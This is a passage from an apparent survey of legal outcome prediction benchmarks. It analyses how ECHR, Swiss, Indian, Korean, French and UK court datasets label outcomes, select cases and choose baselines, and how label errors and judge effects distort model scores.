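*PILOT-Bench* (2026) maps the many official wordings of patent appeal outcomes to a smaller set of labels. The wordings include "affirmed", "affirmed in part", "reversed" and "vacated", and several of them also occur with a new ground of rejection. An applicant whose appeal ends in a reversal with a new ground of rejection has defeated the original objection but faces another. Counting this as a plain reversal would correctly describe what happened to the decision under appeal, but would be misleading about whether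 the applicant is any closer to a patent.

A reversal can also have different causes. *AppellateGen* (2026) links 7,351 Chinese first-instance judgements to the results of their appeals and records the points in dispute, any new facts introduced on appeal and the reason for a reversal. In the American appeals described earlier, the court hears no new evidence, so a reversal means it found an error in the proceedings or the law applied. A Chinese appeal court can consider new facts, so it may reverse a judgement that was correct on the evidence the first court had. A model that sees only the first judgement could not predict such a reversal, and its error would reveal little about how well it applies the law.

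### Violations alleged and violations found

An applicant to the European Court of Human Rights complains that a state has breached particular articles of the Convention, and the court may find a violation of all, some or none of them. *LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021), a collection of English-language legal tasks, includes two tasks based on these cases. In both, the model reads the facts of a case as written by the court. In Task A it names the articles that the court found violated, and in Task B the articles that the state had allegedly violated. Both tasks cover ten articles and use about 11,000 cases, with the latest 1,000 for testing.

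| Model | Found, micro-F1 | Found, macro-F1 | Alleged, micro-F1 | Alleged, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 62.6 | 48.9 | 73.0 | 63.8 |
| BERT | 71.2 | 63.6 | 79.7 | 73.4 |
| Legal-BERT | 70.0 | 64.0 | 80.4 | 74.7 |

All eight models that Chalkidis and colleagues tested scored higher at predicting alleged violations than violations the court found. This is unsurprising because the subject of a case largely determines which articles the applicant invokes. A complaint about a cramped prison cell suggests the article on inhuman or degrading treatment. Whether the court finds a violation depends on how cramped the cell was, how long the applicant spent there and the government's reply.

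The scores on violations found are still fairly high, but much of that may come from recognising the subject of the case. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel, 2022) gives counts for a slightly different version of the same data. Of 991 test cases with at least one alleged violation, only 289 contain an allegation that failed. In the other 702, or 71 per cent, the violations found are the same as those alleged. A program that identified the allegations and assumed they all succeeded would get these cases completely right without assessing the merits of any complaint.

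### The two meanings of "no violation"

Valvoda and colleagues argue that the usual label hides this problem. Most benchmarks of this kind label each article 1 if the court found a violation and 0 otherwise. Suppose an applicant complains under Articles 3 and 8, and the court finds a violation of Article 3 only. With 14 articles, the label has a single 1 and thirteen 0s. The 0 for Article 8 records a failed claim, while the other twelve mean only that nobody raised those articles. A model can get most of the 0s right by ruling out articles unrelated to the facts, such as the right to marry in a case about prison conditions.

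A failed claim matters as much to a lawyer as a successful one because, in a system based on precedent, a successful claim extends the law to new facts and a rejected claim marks a limit. Valvoda and colleagues call these positive and negative outcomes, and label each article as violation, rejected claim or not claimed. They also build in the rule that the court decides on an article if and only if the applicant has claimed it.

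Their *claim–outcome model* has two parts. One estimates the probability that the applicant claimed an article, and the other estimates the probability of a violation if the applicant did. The three outcomes then follow:

p(violation) = p(claimed) × p(violation if claimed)

p(rejected claim) = p(claimed) × (1 − p(violation if claimed))

p(not claimed) = 1 − p(claimed)

If the first part gives 0.9 and the second 0.4, the probabilities are 0.36 for a violation, 0.54 for a rejected claim and 0.10 for no claim, so the model predicts a rejected claim. A second design, the *joint model*, uses one classifier to choose among the three values. The simplest baseline uses two separate classifiers, one for violations and one for rejected claims, so it can predict that the court both found a violation of an article and rejected the claim.

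All of these models treat the articles as independent once the facts are known. Valvoda and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a breach of one right does not entail a breach of another. The assumption is less convincing for Article 13, the right to an effective remedy for breaches of the other rights.

The earlier dataset lists only the main claims in each case. Valvoda and colleagues extracted all the claims from the court's database for their corpus. Failed claims are much more common there, with at least one in 560 of the 1,034 test cases. The table gives micro-averaged F1 on this corpus for three language models, one of which, Longformer, is designed for long texts.

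| Design | Language model | Violations | Rejected claims | Not claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | BERT | 75.06 | 6.62 | – |
| Separate classifiers | LEGAL-BERT | 74.85 | 10.09 | – |
| Joint | LEGAL-BERT | 76.96 | 21.93 | 95.71 |
| Joint | Longformer | 77.15 | 16.24 | 95.49 |
| Claim–outcome | BERT | 74.80 | 24.01 | 95.53 |

Random guessing scored 11.12 on rejected claims, so the separate classifiers did worse than chance there while scoring about 75 on violations. The paper's summary presents 75.06 and 10.09 as one model's results, but they come from different language models, and the gap for BERT alone is even wider. On rejected claims, the claim–outcome model scored more than twice as high as the best of the separate classifiers and nearly twice as high as a second baseline, a pair of classifiers sharing one language model, which scored 12.90. It did not improve on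 violations, where the joint model scored slightly higher. On the older corpus, with only the main claims, the best score for rejected claims was 14.84.

A shortage of examples does not seem to explain the low scores for rejected claims. Most articles have fewer rejected claims than violations, but Valvoda and colleagues checked Articles 8 and 13, where rejected claims outnumber violations, and found that rejected claims were still much harder to predict. For Article 13, which has 1,197 examples of rejected claims and 1,031 of violations, the separate classifiers did not identify a single rejected claim correctly.

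They prefer a legal explanation. A court that finds a violation often applies an earlier case with similar facts. A court that rejects a claim more often has to *distinguish* the case, which means explaining why an earlier decision in an applicant's favour does not fit. Successful claims under an article may therefore resemble each other, while failed claims fail for many different reasons. This is plausible, but the experiments do not test it directly. They rule out one simple explanation based on the amount of data, but leave others open, such as that the court-written facts give too little detail about the government's side.

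*Wetjen and Others v. Germany* illustrates the difference between the designs. The state had taken children into foster care because their religious parents caned them. The parents complained under Article 8, which protects family life, and lost. The training data contained two related cases. In *Suss*, a father denied access to his daughter also lost, while in *Shuruk* the court found a violation in a dispute over sending a child to another country. A classifier trained only on violations has no label connecting *Suss* with Article 8, and one trained only on rejected claims has no label connecting *Shuruk* with it. The best baselines for violations and for rejected claims both got *Wetjen* wrong. The best claim–outcome model, which learned from both cases that Article 8 was at issue, got it right.

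Valvoda and colleagues attribute the better scores to claims and violations both being fairly easy to predict, which lets a model find some rejected claims by comparing the two. They do not take the scores as a sign of legal understanding. An F1 of 24 also means that most of the model's predictions of failure are wrong, that it misses most of the failures, or both.

A simpler remedy is to include the applicant's claims in the model's input. Valvoda and colleagues reject this because claims depend on lawyers' work, whereas they consider the facts to be available before the court deals with the case. But the facts in their data come from the court's judgement, which is written after the applicant complains. The complaints would therefore be the more realistic input for forecasting.

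*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* takes this route by asking the model only whether the court found a violation of Article 10, on freedom of expression, and telling it to ignore all other articles. The answer "no" can then only mean that the claim failed. Medvedeva and colleagues avoided the confusion differently, by giving each human rights case a single label. Every applicant claims something, so "no violation" means that every claim failed. But their other label, "at least one violation", doesn't distinguish an applicant who won on every article from one who won on only one of five.

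## How cases are selected and labels extracted from court records

Judges write their rulings in prose, so researchers must convert them into labels before scoring a model. In large benchmarks, a program assigns most of the labels and gets some wrong. Researchers also exclude many cases, sometimes because the program could not parse them. Label errors affect how well a score measures agreement with the court, and the choice of cases determines which disputes the score applies to.

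### Court metadata and search patterns in Switzerland

A few labels can be assigned without reading the judgement because they follow from how the court organises its work. Niklaus and colleagues took the area of law of each Swiss appeal from the chamber that heard it, but they had to extract the outcome from the text. They downloaded the judgements from entscheidsuche.ch and processed them with a program that used the structure of the web pages and *regular expressions*, patterns that match particular wordings.

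The program had to find the ruling and then one or more of six outcomes in it: approval, partial approval, dismissal, partial dismissal, inadmissible (the appeal has a formal defect or lies outside the court's powers) and written off (the case has become pointless, for example because the parties settled). In the disability insurance case described earlier, the outcome was approval. Many rulings answer several requests, so Niklaus and colleagues kept only the main one. The table shows how many cases were left after each step.

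| Step | German | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided from 2000 to 2020 | 95,449 | 51,748 | 8,643 |
| Ruling found | 95,273 | 49,132 | 8,457 |
| Outcome found | 84,083 | 49,083 | 8,441 |
| Approval or dismissal only | 49,882 | 31,094 | 4,292 |

The program found no ruling in 5.1 per cent of the French judgements and 0.2 per cent of the German ones. Where it did find a ruling, it found no outcome in 11.7 per cent of the German cases and 0.1 per cent of the French. The same court wrote all of these judgements, so the differences probably come from the search patterns, which have to differ between languages. These figures do not measure how often the program picked the wrong outcome.

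### A keyword rule for Indian courts

*NyayaAnumana and INLegalLlama* (2024) presents the largest Indian dataset for legal judgement prediction, with 702,945 cases selected from about 2.28 million documents on the legal search engine IndianKanoon. A program labels the cases by searching the last 750 words of each judgement, where the court usually states its decision, for "appeal", "petition" or "case". If a word such as "allowed" or "granted" appears nearby, the label is acceptance. "Dismissed" or "rejected" indicates rejection, and "partly" indicates partial acceptance. If "no" or "not" appears close to the key term, the program reverses the label.

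The reversal gives the right label for "No appeal is allowed", where "allowed" suggests acceptance and the "no" beside "appeal" changes this to rejection. Applied literally, though, the rule gives the wrong label for another of the paper's examples, "The appeal has no proper evidence and hence we reject it". Here "reject" correctly suggests rejection, but the "no" that belongs to "proper evidence" is only two words away from "appeal", so the rule reverses the label to acceptance. The program may have a safeguard against this, since the paper presents the sentence as a rejection, but the published description of the rule does not include one or give an error rate.

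A keyword rule can mislabel a case even when the text contains no negation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal granted most of the claim and dismissed the rest. A program that searched for outcome keywords near "claim" might find only "dismissed" and label the case a loss for the claimant.

The dataset's own statistics suggest that the rule, or the way the researchers applied it, missed most partial successes. The published percentages imply that about 6,650 of the 38,321 Supreme Court cases were labelled partly accepted. The total stays at about 6,650 when the paper adds roughly 449,000 High Court cases, and again when it adds tribunals, district courts and daily orders. Almost none of the 667,000 or so cases from these other courts can therefore have the label. Some of them were surely appeals allowed in part, which must have received another label or been dropped. Even on Supreme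 Court cases, the highest F1 for partial acceptance was 0.31, compared with 0.77 for rejection and 0.76 for full acceptance. Partial success may be hard to predict, or its labels may be unreliable, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

### A trained parser for Korean money orders

The Korean civil labels depend on two sums of money, which are harder to find than the word "dismissed". Hwang and colleagues note that judges write compactly. For example, a judge may write that A and B pay C $100 each, rather than listing the two payments separately. A rule that took the only amount in this sentence would record half of the award.

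Hwang and colleagues therefore trained a *parser*, a program that turns a sentence into structured data. They fine-tuned mt5-small, a small multilingual language model, on 160 examples. Each example paired a claim or ruling with the information to extract: who pays, who receives the money, how much, and who bears the litigation costs.

In the road accident case, the parser has to extract the award from a ruling that also contains two interest rates, several dates and an equal division of the costs. It must also identify the body in charge of the road as the payer and the insurer as the recipient, and extract the sum claimed. A mistake in either amount changes the claim acceptance degree. In a case with two defendants, if the parser missed the word "each" in the ruling but not in the claim, a claim granted in full would be labelled as half granted.

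Some errors may arise before parsing. Korean courts release judgements as PDF files or page images, so a program must first recognise the characters in the images. Hwang and colleagues trained another model to correct misread characters, but in their tests it missed about a quarter of the corrections it should have made (a recall of 74.6 per cent). People processed the pages on which the programs were least confident, but a misread digit could still go unnoticed and change a label.

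### Language models as annotators

General-purpose language models can label rulings without training examples. Ribeiro de Faria, Xie and Steffek (2024), in *Automatic Information Extraction From Employment Tribunal Judgements Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 260 judgements of the UK Employment Tribunal, which decides disputes between workers and employers. They prompted it to extract the facts, claims, legal sources, outcome, orders and reasons, and to label each case as a win, partial win or loss for the claimant, or as "other". A legal expert supervised by a law professor checked the answers.

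GPT-4 described the outcome correctly in 99.6 per cent of the cases but chose the right label in only 91.2 per cent, so most of its errors came from fitting the outcome into the label scheme. It chose the wrong label in about 23 cases, and in 16 of these the claimant had withdrawn the claim. Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues counted a withdrawal as a loss. GPT-4 usually did the same, but in these 16 cases it answered "other".

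With earlier versions of the prompt, GPT-4 made a different mistake on later judgements about costs or compensation. A tribunal may decide these matters separately, in a judgement that also retells the original claims. GPT-4 counted those claims and sometimes labelled the outcome "partly wins" when the claimant had won or lost the only point still open. Adding an instruction to ignore claims decided earlier fixed this. Rewording the prompt did not help with a case that had 14 claimants. GPT-4 gave only the first two outcomes and wrote that the others could be organised in the same way.

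The accuracy figure also depends on what the expert accepted as correct. If the tribunal awarded less than the claimant had wanted, GPT-4 still answered "claimant wins", and the expert counted this as correct because the judgements often do not state the sum claimed. The Korean scheme would label the same result a partial success. If both the claim and the employer's counterclaim succeeded, "partly wins" was correct. Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues accepted this convention because it was defensible and GPT-4 applied it consistently. The 91.2 per cent therefore partly measures consistency, and experts who had fixed their own rules before seeing the answers might have reached a different figure.

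Only 124 of the 260 judgements had enough information about facts, claims and outcome to be useful for prediction. The label was right for 95.2 per cent of these, with a stated margin of error of 2.6 points at 95 per cent confidence. That margin fits a sample of 260, but the same formula gives 3.8 points for 124 cases, so the accuracy could plausibly be from 91 to 99 per cent.

Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, compared a language model with human annotators at labelling French appeals about where children should live after their parents separate. Using the labels, the study found that models trained on a single judge's rulings predict better than a general model. Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and third-year law students both extracted the outcome before and after the appeal, and Zambrano scored them against 500 rulings that he had annotated himself. The table gives Cohen's kappa,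 where 0 is again chance level.

| Label | Students | Llama, prompt used for the dataset | Llama, best of three longer prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome in the trial court | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Outcome on appeal | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The trial court's decision was harder to find because the appeal judgement may recount several earlier decisions, some of which another court had since changed. A more detailed prompt helped a great deal with this task. Zambrano concludes that the model is comparable to human experts and reliable enough. The comparison is loose because the humans were third-year students, not experts, and their results on appeal outcomes cover 341 rulings while the model's cover 474.

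Error rates also vary by outcome, which the average does not show. On appeal outcomes, Llama missed 9 of 65 rulings for shared custody but only 6 of 285 in favour of the mother. Zambrano excluded 966 rulings with rarer outcomes from the dataset, but excluding such rulings depends on the model recognising them. The published precision figures imply that the model gave one of the three common labels to at least 14 rulings in the sample that had some other outcome.

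### What a check of 40 cases can establish

Hwang and colleagues checked the Korean benchmark's extracted labels by hand in around 40 examples from each dataset and found no errors. This is reassuring, but samples this small could still miss a fair number of mistakes.

Suppose the true error rate is e and the 40 examples are a random sample. The probability that all 40 are correct is (1 − e)^40. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean sample 5 per cent of the time is the solution of

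(1 − e)^40 = 0.05,

which gives

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 0.072.

Finding no errors in a sample of 40 therefore rules out error rates above about 7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If 2 per cent of the labels were wrong, a sample of that size would still contain no errors 45 per cent of the time. Lowering the upper limit to 1 per cent would have required 299 examples without an error.

A small sample gives even less information about rare outcomes. Fully accepted claims make up only 1.7 per cent of the Korean civil cases, so the probability that 40 random cases include none is (1 − 0.017)^40, or about one half. The check could easily miss the problem even if the parser were wrong about every one of these claims. A better design would draw a fixed number of cases from each class, plus extra cases of the kinds the parser is most likely to get wrong, such as rulings with several payers.

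### Random label errors

Label errors usually lower a score, and for binary outcomes it is easy to calculate by how much. Let a be a model's true accuracy, meaning its agreement with what the court actually decided. Suppose each label is wrong with probability e, regardless of the case and of the model's answer. The model's answer matches the label in two situations. Either both are right, with probability a(1 − e), or both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)e, since with only two outcomes two wrong answers must be the same. The expected score is therefore

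score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

| True accuracy | Score at 2% label errors | Score at 5% | Score at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.0 | 95.0 | 93.0 |
| 90% | 88.4 | 86.0 | 84.4 |
| 80% | 78.8 | 77.0 | 75.8 |
| 60% | 59.6 | 59.0 | 58.6 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Label errors lower the scores of strong models the most and don't lower the score of a model that guesses at random. If e is the label error rate, the errors multiply the gap between any two models' scores by 1 − 2e, but the better model still scores higher on average. Anyone who knows e can calculate a model's true accuracy as a = (score − e) / (1 − 2e).

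Label errors affect the rarer outcome more than the overall accuracy suggests. In the invented test set of 80 dismissals and 20 approvals, a 5 per cent error rate turns, on average, four dismissals into approvals and one approval into a dismissal. Four of the 23 labelled approvals are then false. Model B, which was right in 90 cases, now scores 86 per cent with the same predictions, while the constant answer "dismissed" falls from 80 to 77 per cent. The model's gain over baseline drops from 0.50 to 0.39, and its F1 for approvals from 0.74 to 0.66.

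With more than two outcomes, a wrong prediction is less likely to match a wrong label, so label errors lower scores slightly more than they do with two. The ceiling on accuracy is still 1 − e, where e is the share of labels that are wrong, so a high score can be evidence about the labels. Accuracy of 97.6 per cent on charges in *CAIL2018* would be almost impossible if more than 2.4 per cent of the charge labels were wrong at random.

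### Errors that a model can learn

The calculation no longer holds if the label errors follow a pattern. Suppose a program applies the Indian keyword rule literally and labels appeals as accepted when the court writes that they have no evidence and rejects them. Suppose also that six of the 100 appeals in a test set are of this kind. Models C and D both match the court in 80 of the other 94 cases. Model C correctly predicts that the six appeals fail, while Model D has learned from the training labels that such appeals succeed.

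| | Agreement with the court | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Model C | 86% | 80% |
| Model D | 80% | 86% |

The benchmark ranks the worse model first and gives it credit for learning the opposite of the law. Six random errors in 100 labels would limit even a perfect model to about 94 per cent, but a model that reproduced the labelling rule's mistakes could score 100, so there is no ceiling on scores to reveal the problem. Holding back a test set does not help, because the same rule labelled both the training and the test cases.

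Testing a model on labels from another source can expose the problem. In *NyayaAnumana and INLegalLlama*, the model InLegalBERT was right in 83 to 87 per cent of the Supreme Court cases from the new dataset but in only 72 per cent of those in ILDC, an older Indian dataset. The paper attributes the gap to errors in ILDC's text. A program meant to expand abbreviations had turned "concerned" into "companycerned" and "notation" into "numbertion" in some texts. Such errors could well lower a score, but the model may also have learned patterns produced by the keyword rule that do not carry over to labels made in another way. Labelling a few hundred cases from each dataset by hand would help to distinguish between these explanations.

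Labelling errors that share a cause are easier to correct, once someone finds them, than random misreadings. For example, a single instruction about withdrawn claims might have removed 16 of GPT-4's 23 labelling errors on the tribunal cases.

### Disputes that end without a published judgement

Even perfect labels describe only the cases in the dataset. In Great Britain, a worker must normally attempt conciliation before going to the Employment Tribunal. The tribunal never hears disputes that are settled this way, and it rejects some other claims after a preliminary look at the forms. Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues therefore warn that the judgements do not represent employment disputes as a whole. Parties presumably settle more readily when they agree on who would win, so the disputes that reach a judgement are probably harder to predict than average.

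Some settled cases end in a judgement, but with a misleading label. When a worker withdraws a claim because the employer has agreed to pay, the tribunal dismisses the claim, and the case is labelled "claimant loses". That label suits a study of how often tribunals enforce employment rights, but it is wrong for a worker who wants to know whether a claim is likely to bring any money.

Other claimants win because nobody opposes them. In 26 of the 260 judgements, the tribunal used a rule that lets it decide without hearing an employer who has not responded in time or does not contest the claim. GPT-4's summaries of the facts mentioned this rule in only 9 of the 26 cases. For the other 17, the training data might pair an ordinary workplace dispute with a claimant win, with no sign that the lack of opposition may have decided the case.

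Publication narrows the selection further. Many judgements are very short because a tribunal that gives its reasons orally writes them down only when a party asks within 14 days. Of the 163 one-page judgements in the sample, only 39 contained enough information for prediction, compared with 85 of the 97 longer ones. A benchmark built from the usable cases will consist mostly of disputes in which the tribunal had a reason to write at length.

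According to Hwang and colleagues, the Korean courts' online service provided only final decisions, which can no longer be appealed, for 1,000 won each. A trial judgement under appeal was therefore missing until the appeal ended, so recent data would contain too many judgements that both sides had accepted. Korean courts produce about 1.5 million judgements a year, so the collection's 63,439 judgements from 2018 to 2021 cover roughly 1 per cent of the output for those years.

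The French appeal judgements come from a database that may be incomplete. Zambrano found gaps in the data for some judges, but the sequence of decisions was unbroken for most, which he takes as a sign that the gaps are not systematic. The unbroken sequences make a missing year unlikely, but the database could still tend to omit a certain type of case.

### Cases that researchers remove

Researchers then apply their own filters. The effect on a score depends largely on whether a user could apply the same filter before the decision. For example, a lawyer knows from the start whether a case has several defendants or a counterclaim. If a benchmark excludes such cases, the lawyer can tell that its scores do not cover them.

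The Swiss filters differ because they depend on the outcome. Niklaus and colleagues removed inadmissible and written-off appeals because a model could not infer the formal reasons for these outcomes from the facts, which do not contain them. They also removed cases in which the court approved one part of the main request and dismissed another. These filters removed 56,339 of the 141,607 appeals with a known outcome, or 40 per cent. Someone about to appeal cannot know whether their case will end in one of the removed outcomes. Approvals make up 22.5 per cent of the remaining cases but only 13.6 per cent of all appeals with a known outcome, not counting partial wins among the removed mixed results.

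Removing these cases is reasonable if the aim is to test whether a model can judge the merits of an appeal. But it makes the score a poor guide to an appellant's prospects, because the model is tested only on appeals where the court decided the main request on its merits and granted or rejected it in full.

The Swiss benchmark also merges partial approvals with full ones and partial dismissals with full ones, because the program could hardly distinguish them. This probably affects few cases, since a partial approval usually comes with a dismissal or a finding of inadmissibility, and so most partial wins had already been excluded. The score is therefore little guide to how well a model predicts partial approvals or partial dismissals.

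Removing cases with rare charges, as in *CAIL2018*, also depends on the outcome when the model has to predict the charge. A police officer who wants to know which crime some unusual facts amount to cannot first check that the charge is common. The table sorts the main filters of several benchmarks by whether they depend on the outcome.

| Benchmark | Excluded cases a user could recognise before the decision | Excluded cases a user could recognise only later |
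|---|---|---|
| Swiss appeals | – | Inadmissible, written-off and mixed outcomes; rulings the program could not read |
| Korean criminal cases | Several defendants or charges; all but seven offences | Judgements that are not final; uncertain readings of the sentence |
| Korean civil cases | Counterclaims; all but four types of claim | Judgements that are not final; uncertain readings of the amounts |
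| French custody appeals | – | Outcomes other than mother, father or shared |
| *ChJGBench* | – | Mediated cases; judgements with very short facts or reasoning |

For the data in the Korean rows, Hwang and colleagues discarded results when the parser's confidence was low or the numbers failed certain checks. This should make the remaining labels more accurate, but it also favours plainly worded rulings. Those may come from simpler disputes, which could make the remaining cases less representative.

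*ChJGBench* also changes the mix of cases, because Hu and colleagues wanted more unusual charges and disputes than a random sample would contain. Within each year and type of case, they calculated a flattened share for each category by taking the square root of its real share and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The sampling probability is 0.3 times the real share plus 0.7 times the flattened share. If two categories make up 90 and 10 per cent of the real cases, their flattened shares are 75 and 25 per cent, and their sampling probabilities are 79.5 and 20.5 per cent.

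If a model scored 0.9 on the common category and 0.5 on the rare one, its average would be 0.82 on the benchmark and 0.86 on the court's real caseload. The benchmark is better for assessing performance on unusual cases, and a court could estimate how the model would do on its own caseload by recalculating the average with each category's real share. The court couldn't make this correction for settled, mediated or unpublished cases, because the benchmark contains no scores for them.

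## What a score should be compared with

The mix of cases determines the score a program can get without reading them. In the Swiss benchmark, a program could score about 80 per cent by always predicting dismissal, because the court dismissed more than three quarters of the appeals. The highest score a careful reader could get is harder to establish, because two judges may decide the same case differently. Both scores can change as the law and the caseload change.

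### Swiss appeals and the constant answer

Niklaus and colleagues compared their models with always giving the same answer, with guessing at random in proportion to the labels in the training data, and with a linear classifier based on short word sequences. The table gives both accuracy and macro-F1.

| | German | | French | | Italian | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
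| Always "dismissal" | 80.3 | 44.5 | 81.5 | 44.9 | 81.3 | 44.8 |
| Random guesses | 66.7 | 50.0 | 66.3 | 50.0 | 69.9 | 48.8 |
| Word sequences | 65.4 | 52.6 | 71.2 | 56.6 | 67.4 | 53.9 |
| BERT, start of the facts only | 74.0 | 63.7 | 74.7 | 58.6 | 76.1 | 55.2 |
| BERT, up to four segments | 77.1 | 68.5 | 80.2 | 70.2 | 75.8 | 57.1 |

Both versions of BERT score higher than the constant answer on macro-F1 in every language, but lower on accuracy. One reason for the lower accuracy is that Niklaus and colleagues repeated the approvals in the training data to keep the models from predicting approval too rarely. This makes the models predict approval more often, which lowers accuracy when four appeals in five fail.

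Always giving the same answer sets too low a floor for macro-F1, because random guessing can score higher. Suppose the court approves a share p of appeals, and a program answers "approval" at random in a share q of them. On a large test set, its F1 is about 2pq / (p + q) for approvals and 2(1 − p)(1 − q) / (2 − p − q) for dismissals. The average of the two is highest when q = p, where it equals 0.5 (50 on a 100-point scale) for any p. Raising the floor from 44.5 to 50 lowers the best German model's gain from 0.43 to 0.37.

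A model that receives only part of the input is a more demanding baseline, as in the Korean experiments with only the name of the offence. The Swiss results include a similar baseline, because standard BERT reads only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). It achieved about three quarters of the longer-input model's improvement over random guessing in German, but less than half in French, where more of the texts are very long.

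Performance differs greatly between areas of law, which the averages don't show. In German penal cases, the longer model had an accuracy of 88.4 per cent, against 79.0 for the constant answer. In public law it had 64.8 per cent against 79.4, and its macro-F1 of 53.7 was barely better than random guessing. The approval rates are almost the same (21.0 and 20.6 per cent), so the balance of outcomes cannot explain the difference. Legal experts told Niklaus and colleagues that Swiss penal case law is more uniform. Court clerks also spend a much larger share of their drafting time on the facts in penal cases, and Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge that courts often word the facts to support their reasoning, so the penal texts may contain more clues to the outcome.

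### Gain over baseline across benchmarks

The right constant answer to use as a baseline is not always obvious. According to a review by Zambrano, always predicting that the petitioner wins is right in nearly 68 per cent of US Supreme Court cases, and always predicting "reverse" is right in 63 per cent. A model with 70 per cent accuracy has a gain of 0.19 over the second rule but only 0.06 over the first. The two percentages come from different sets of cases, but a paper that compared its model with the weaker rule would still make the model look much better.

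The same choice of baseline arises when models predict amounts of money. The best model that Pu and colleagues tested on human rights damages had an average error only 10.2 per cent lower than always predicting the median award. Always predicting the mean award gives an average error of €14,940, and the model's error was 34 per cent lower than that. The median is the fairer baseline because no other constant gives a lower average absolute error on the data used to calculate it.

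The next table gives the gain for several benchmarks. It uses accuracy in every row except the one on damages, where the gain is the proportional reduction in error, the same idea with zero error as the perfect score.

| Task and input | Baseline | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights violations 2019, final judgements | 57.6 | 92 | 0.81 |
| French custody appeals, extracted facts | 68.4 | 87.5 | 0.60 |
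| US class actions, complaints | 50.8 | 67 | 0.33 |
| Chinese civil claims, court-found facts | 38.7 | 56.4 | 0.29 |
| US civil litigation, case files | 45 | 61 | 0.29 |
| Korean civil cases, three classes | 56.6 | 67.6 | 0.25 |
| Chinese civil claims, evidence lists | 38.7 | 50.8 | 0.20 |
| Human rights violations 2019, communicated cases | 57.6 | 65 | 0.17 |
| Human rights damages, average error | €11,006 | €9,881 | 0.10 |
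| Korean civil cases, 13 bands | 57.3 | 58.8 | 0.04 |
| Swiss appeals in German, court-written facts | 80.3 | 77.1 | −0.16 |

In *CAIL2018*, the ten most common charges together cover 79 per cent of cases, so the most common charge covers at most that share. The CNN, with an accuracy of 97.6 per cent on charges, therefore makes at least about 89 per cent fewer errors than a model that always predicts the most common charge. The same comparison for prison terms requires the share of cases in the most common interval, which cannot be worked out from accuracy alone.

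The gain corrects only for how common the outcomes are. The two highest rows in the table both rely on finished judgements.

The French result also depends heavily on what the parents requested. Removing the parents' requests and the child's wishes from the inputs lowered the macro-F1 of one version of Zambrano's general model from 0.79 to 0.61. Removing the 14 indicators of parental behaviour, such as abuse, neglect and addiction, did not lower the score. French civil courts may not go beyond what the parties ask for, so when only one parent wants the child to live with them, the outcome is nearly settled. A rule that followed uncontested requests would therefore be a better baseline than always answering "mother", but Zambrano did not test one.

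### Whether knowing the judge helps

If the outcome depends on which judge decides the case, no model that reads only the facts can be right every time. Zambrano tested whether it does, using 18,937 rulings from 10,306 French custody appeals. French custody law suits this test because it lists factors that a judge may consider but doesn't rank them. He trained a separate model for each of 13 presiding judges and a general model on 11,975 rulings by other judges. He then compared the judge-specific models with the general model on held-out rulings by the 13 judges. The table summarises the results of his second run for three types of model.

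| Type of model | Judge's own model did better | Average difference in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 13 of 13 judges | about 5 points |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 9 of 13 | about 3 points |
| Support vector machine | 9 of 13 | about 6 points |

This is a notable advantage for models trained on only about 250 to 660 rulings each. Zambrano's headline comparison, between the best judge-specific score (92.85) and the general model's best (82.63), is less convincing because the two scores come from different test cases. The higher score comes from 63 rulings by one judge in Lyon, only seven of them for shared custody. In the second run, the general model of the same type scored 88.6 on those 63 rulings, and the judge's own model scored 86.5.

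Siblings may account for part of the advantage of the judge-specific models. Each child has a separate ruling, and the 13 judges' cases involve 1.8 children on average. Zambrano held back a fifth of each judge's rulings for testing but does not mention keeping siblings together. If he split them, a judge's own model could have been trained on the ruling for one child and tested on a brother or sister with nearly the same facts. The general model could not benefit in this way because it was trained on other judges' cases.

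The patterns may also be less personal than they appear. Most of the judges sat in one city, so a judge's own model also learns about the local court. A random forest trained on a judge in Besançon scored 92.1 on the rulings of a judge in Saint-Denis, on the island of Réunion, while a model trained on that judge's own rulings scored 84.7. With 72 test rulings, chance may explain much of this gap, but it could then also explain some of the cases where a judge's own model scored higher. A language model extracted the facts from finished judgements, and Zambrano checked only the outcomes by hand, so a feature such as "parental fitness" may record the judge's own conclusion.

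Knowing the judge probably does help, though by less than these averages suggest. Two other studies that Zambrano reviews also suggest that it helps. One model predicted human rights decisions with 65 per cent accuracy from the judges' surnames alone, on evenly balanced data. However, the surnames partly reveal the respondent state, because the judge elected for that state normally sits on the panel. In a study of asylum decisions, the F1 rose from 89.8 to 93.8 when the researchers kept only six judges with extremely high or low grant rates, because those judges were more predictable, not because the law was easier in their cases.

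### The best possible score

Suppose a share r of judges would grant a particular appeal after reading the same text. A model without the judge's identity does best by predicting the more common answer, which is right with probability max(r, 1 − r). Such a model's highest expected accuracy on a benchmark is the average of this value over all the cases.

If all judges would agree on 70 of 100 appeals and would divide 60 to 40 on the other 30, the ceiling on accuracy is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60, or 88 per cent. With a baseline of 80 per cent, a model that scores 84 has a gain of 0.20 by the usual formula, but it has achieved half of the possible improvement over the baseline, (84 − 80) / (88 − 80) = 0.50. A model given the judge's identity could score above 88 per cent, and up to 100 if each judge were perfectly consistent.

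Nobody knows r for real cases, because courts do not have several judges decide the same case separately. Zambrano wanted to run such an experiment but found that judges tend to take offence at the idea. Votes on panels are the nearest substitute. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) explains that at the European Court of Human Rights, three judges handle cases under well-established law, a Chamber of seven decides by majority, and the Grand Chamber has 17 judges.

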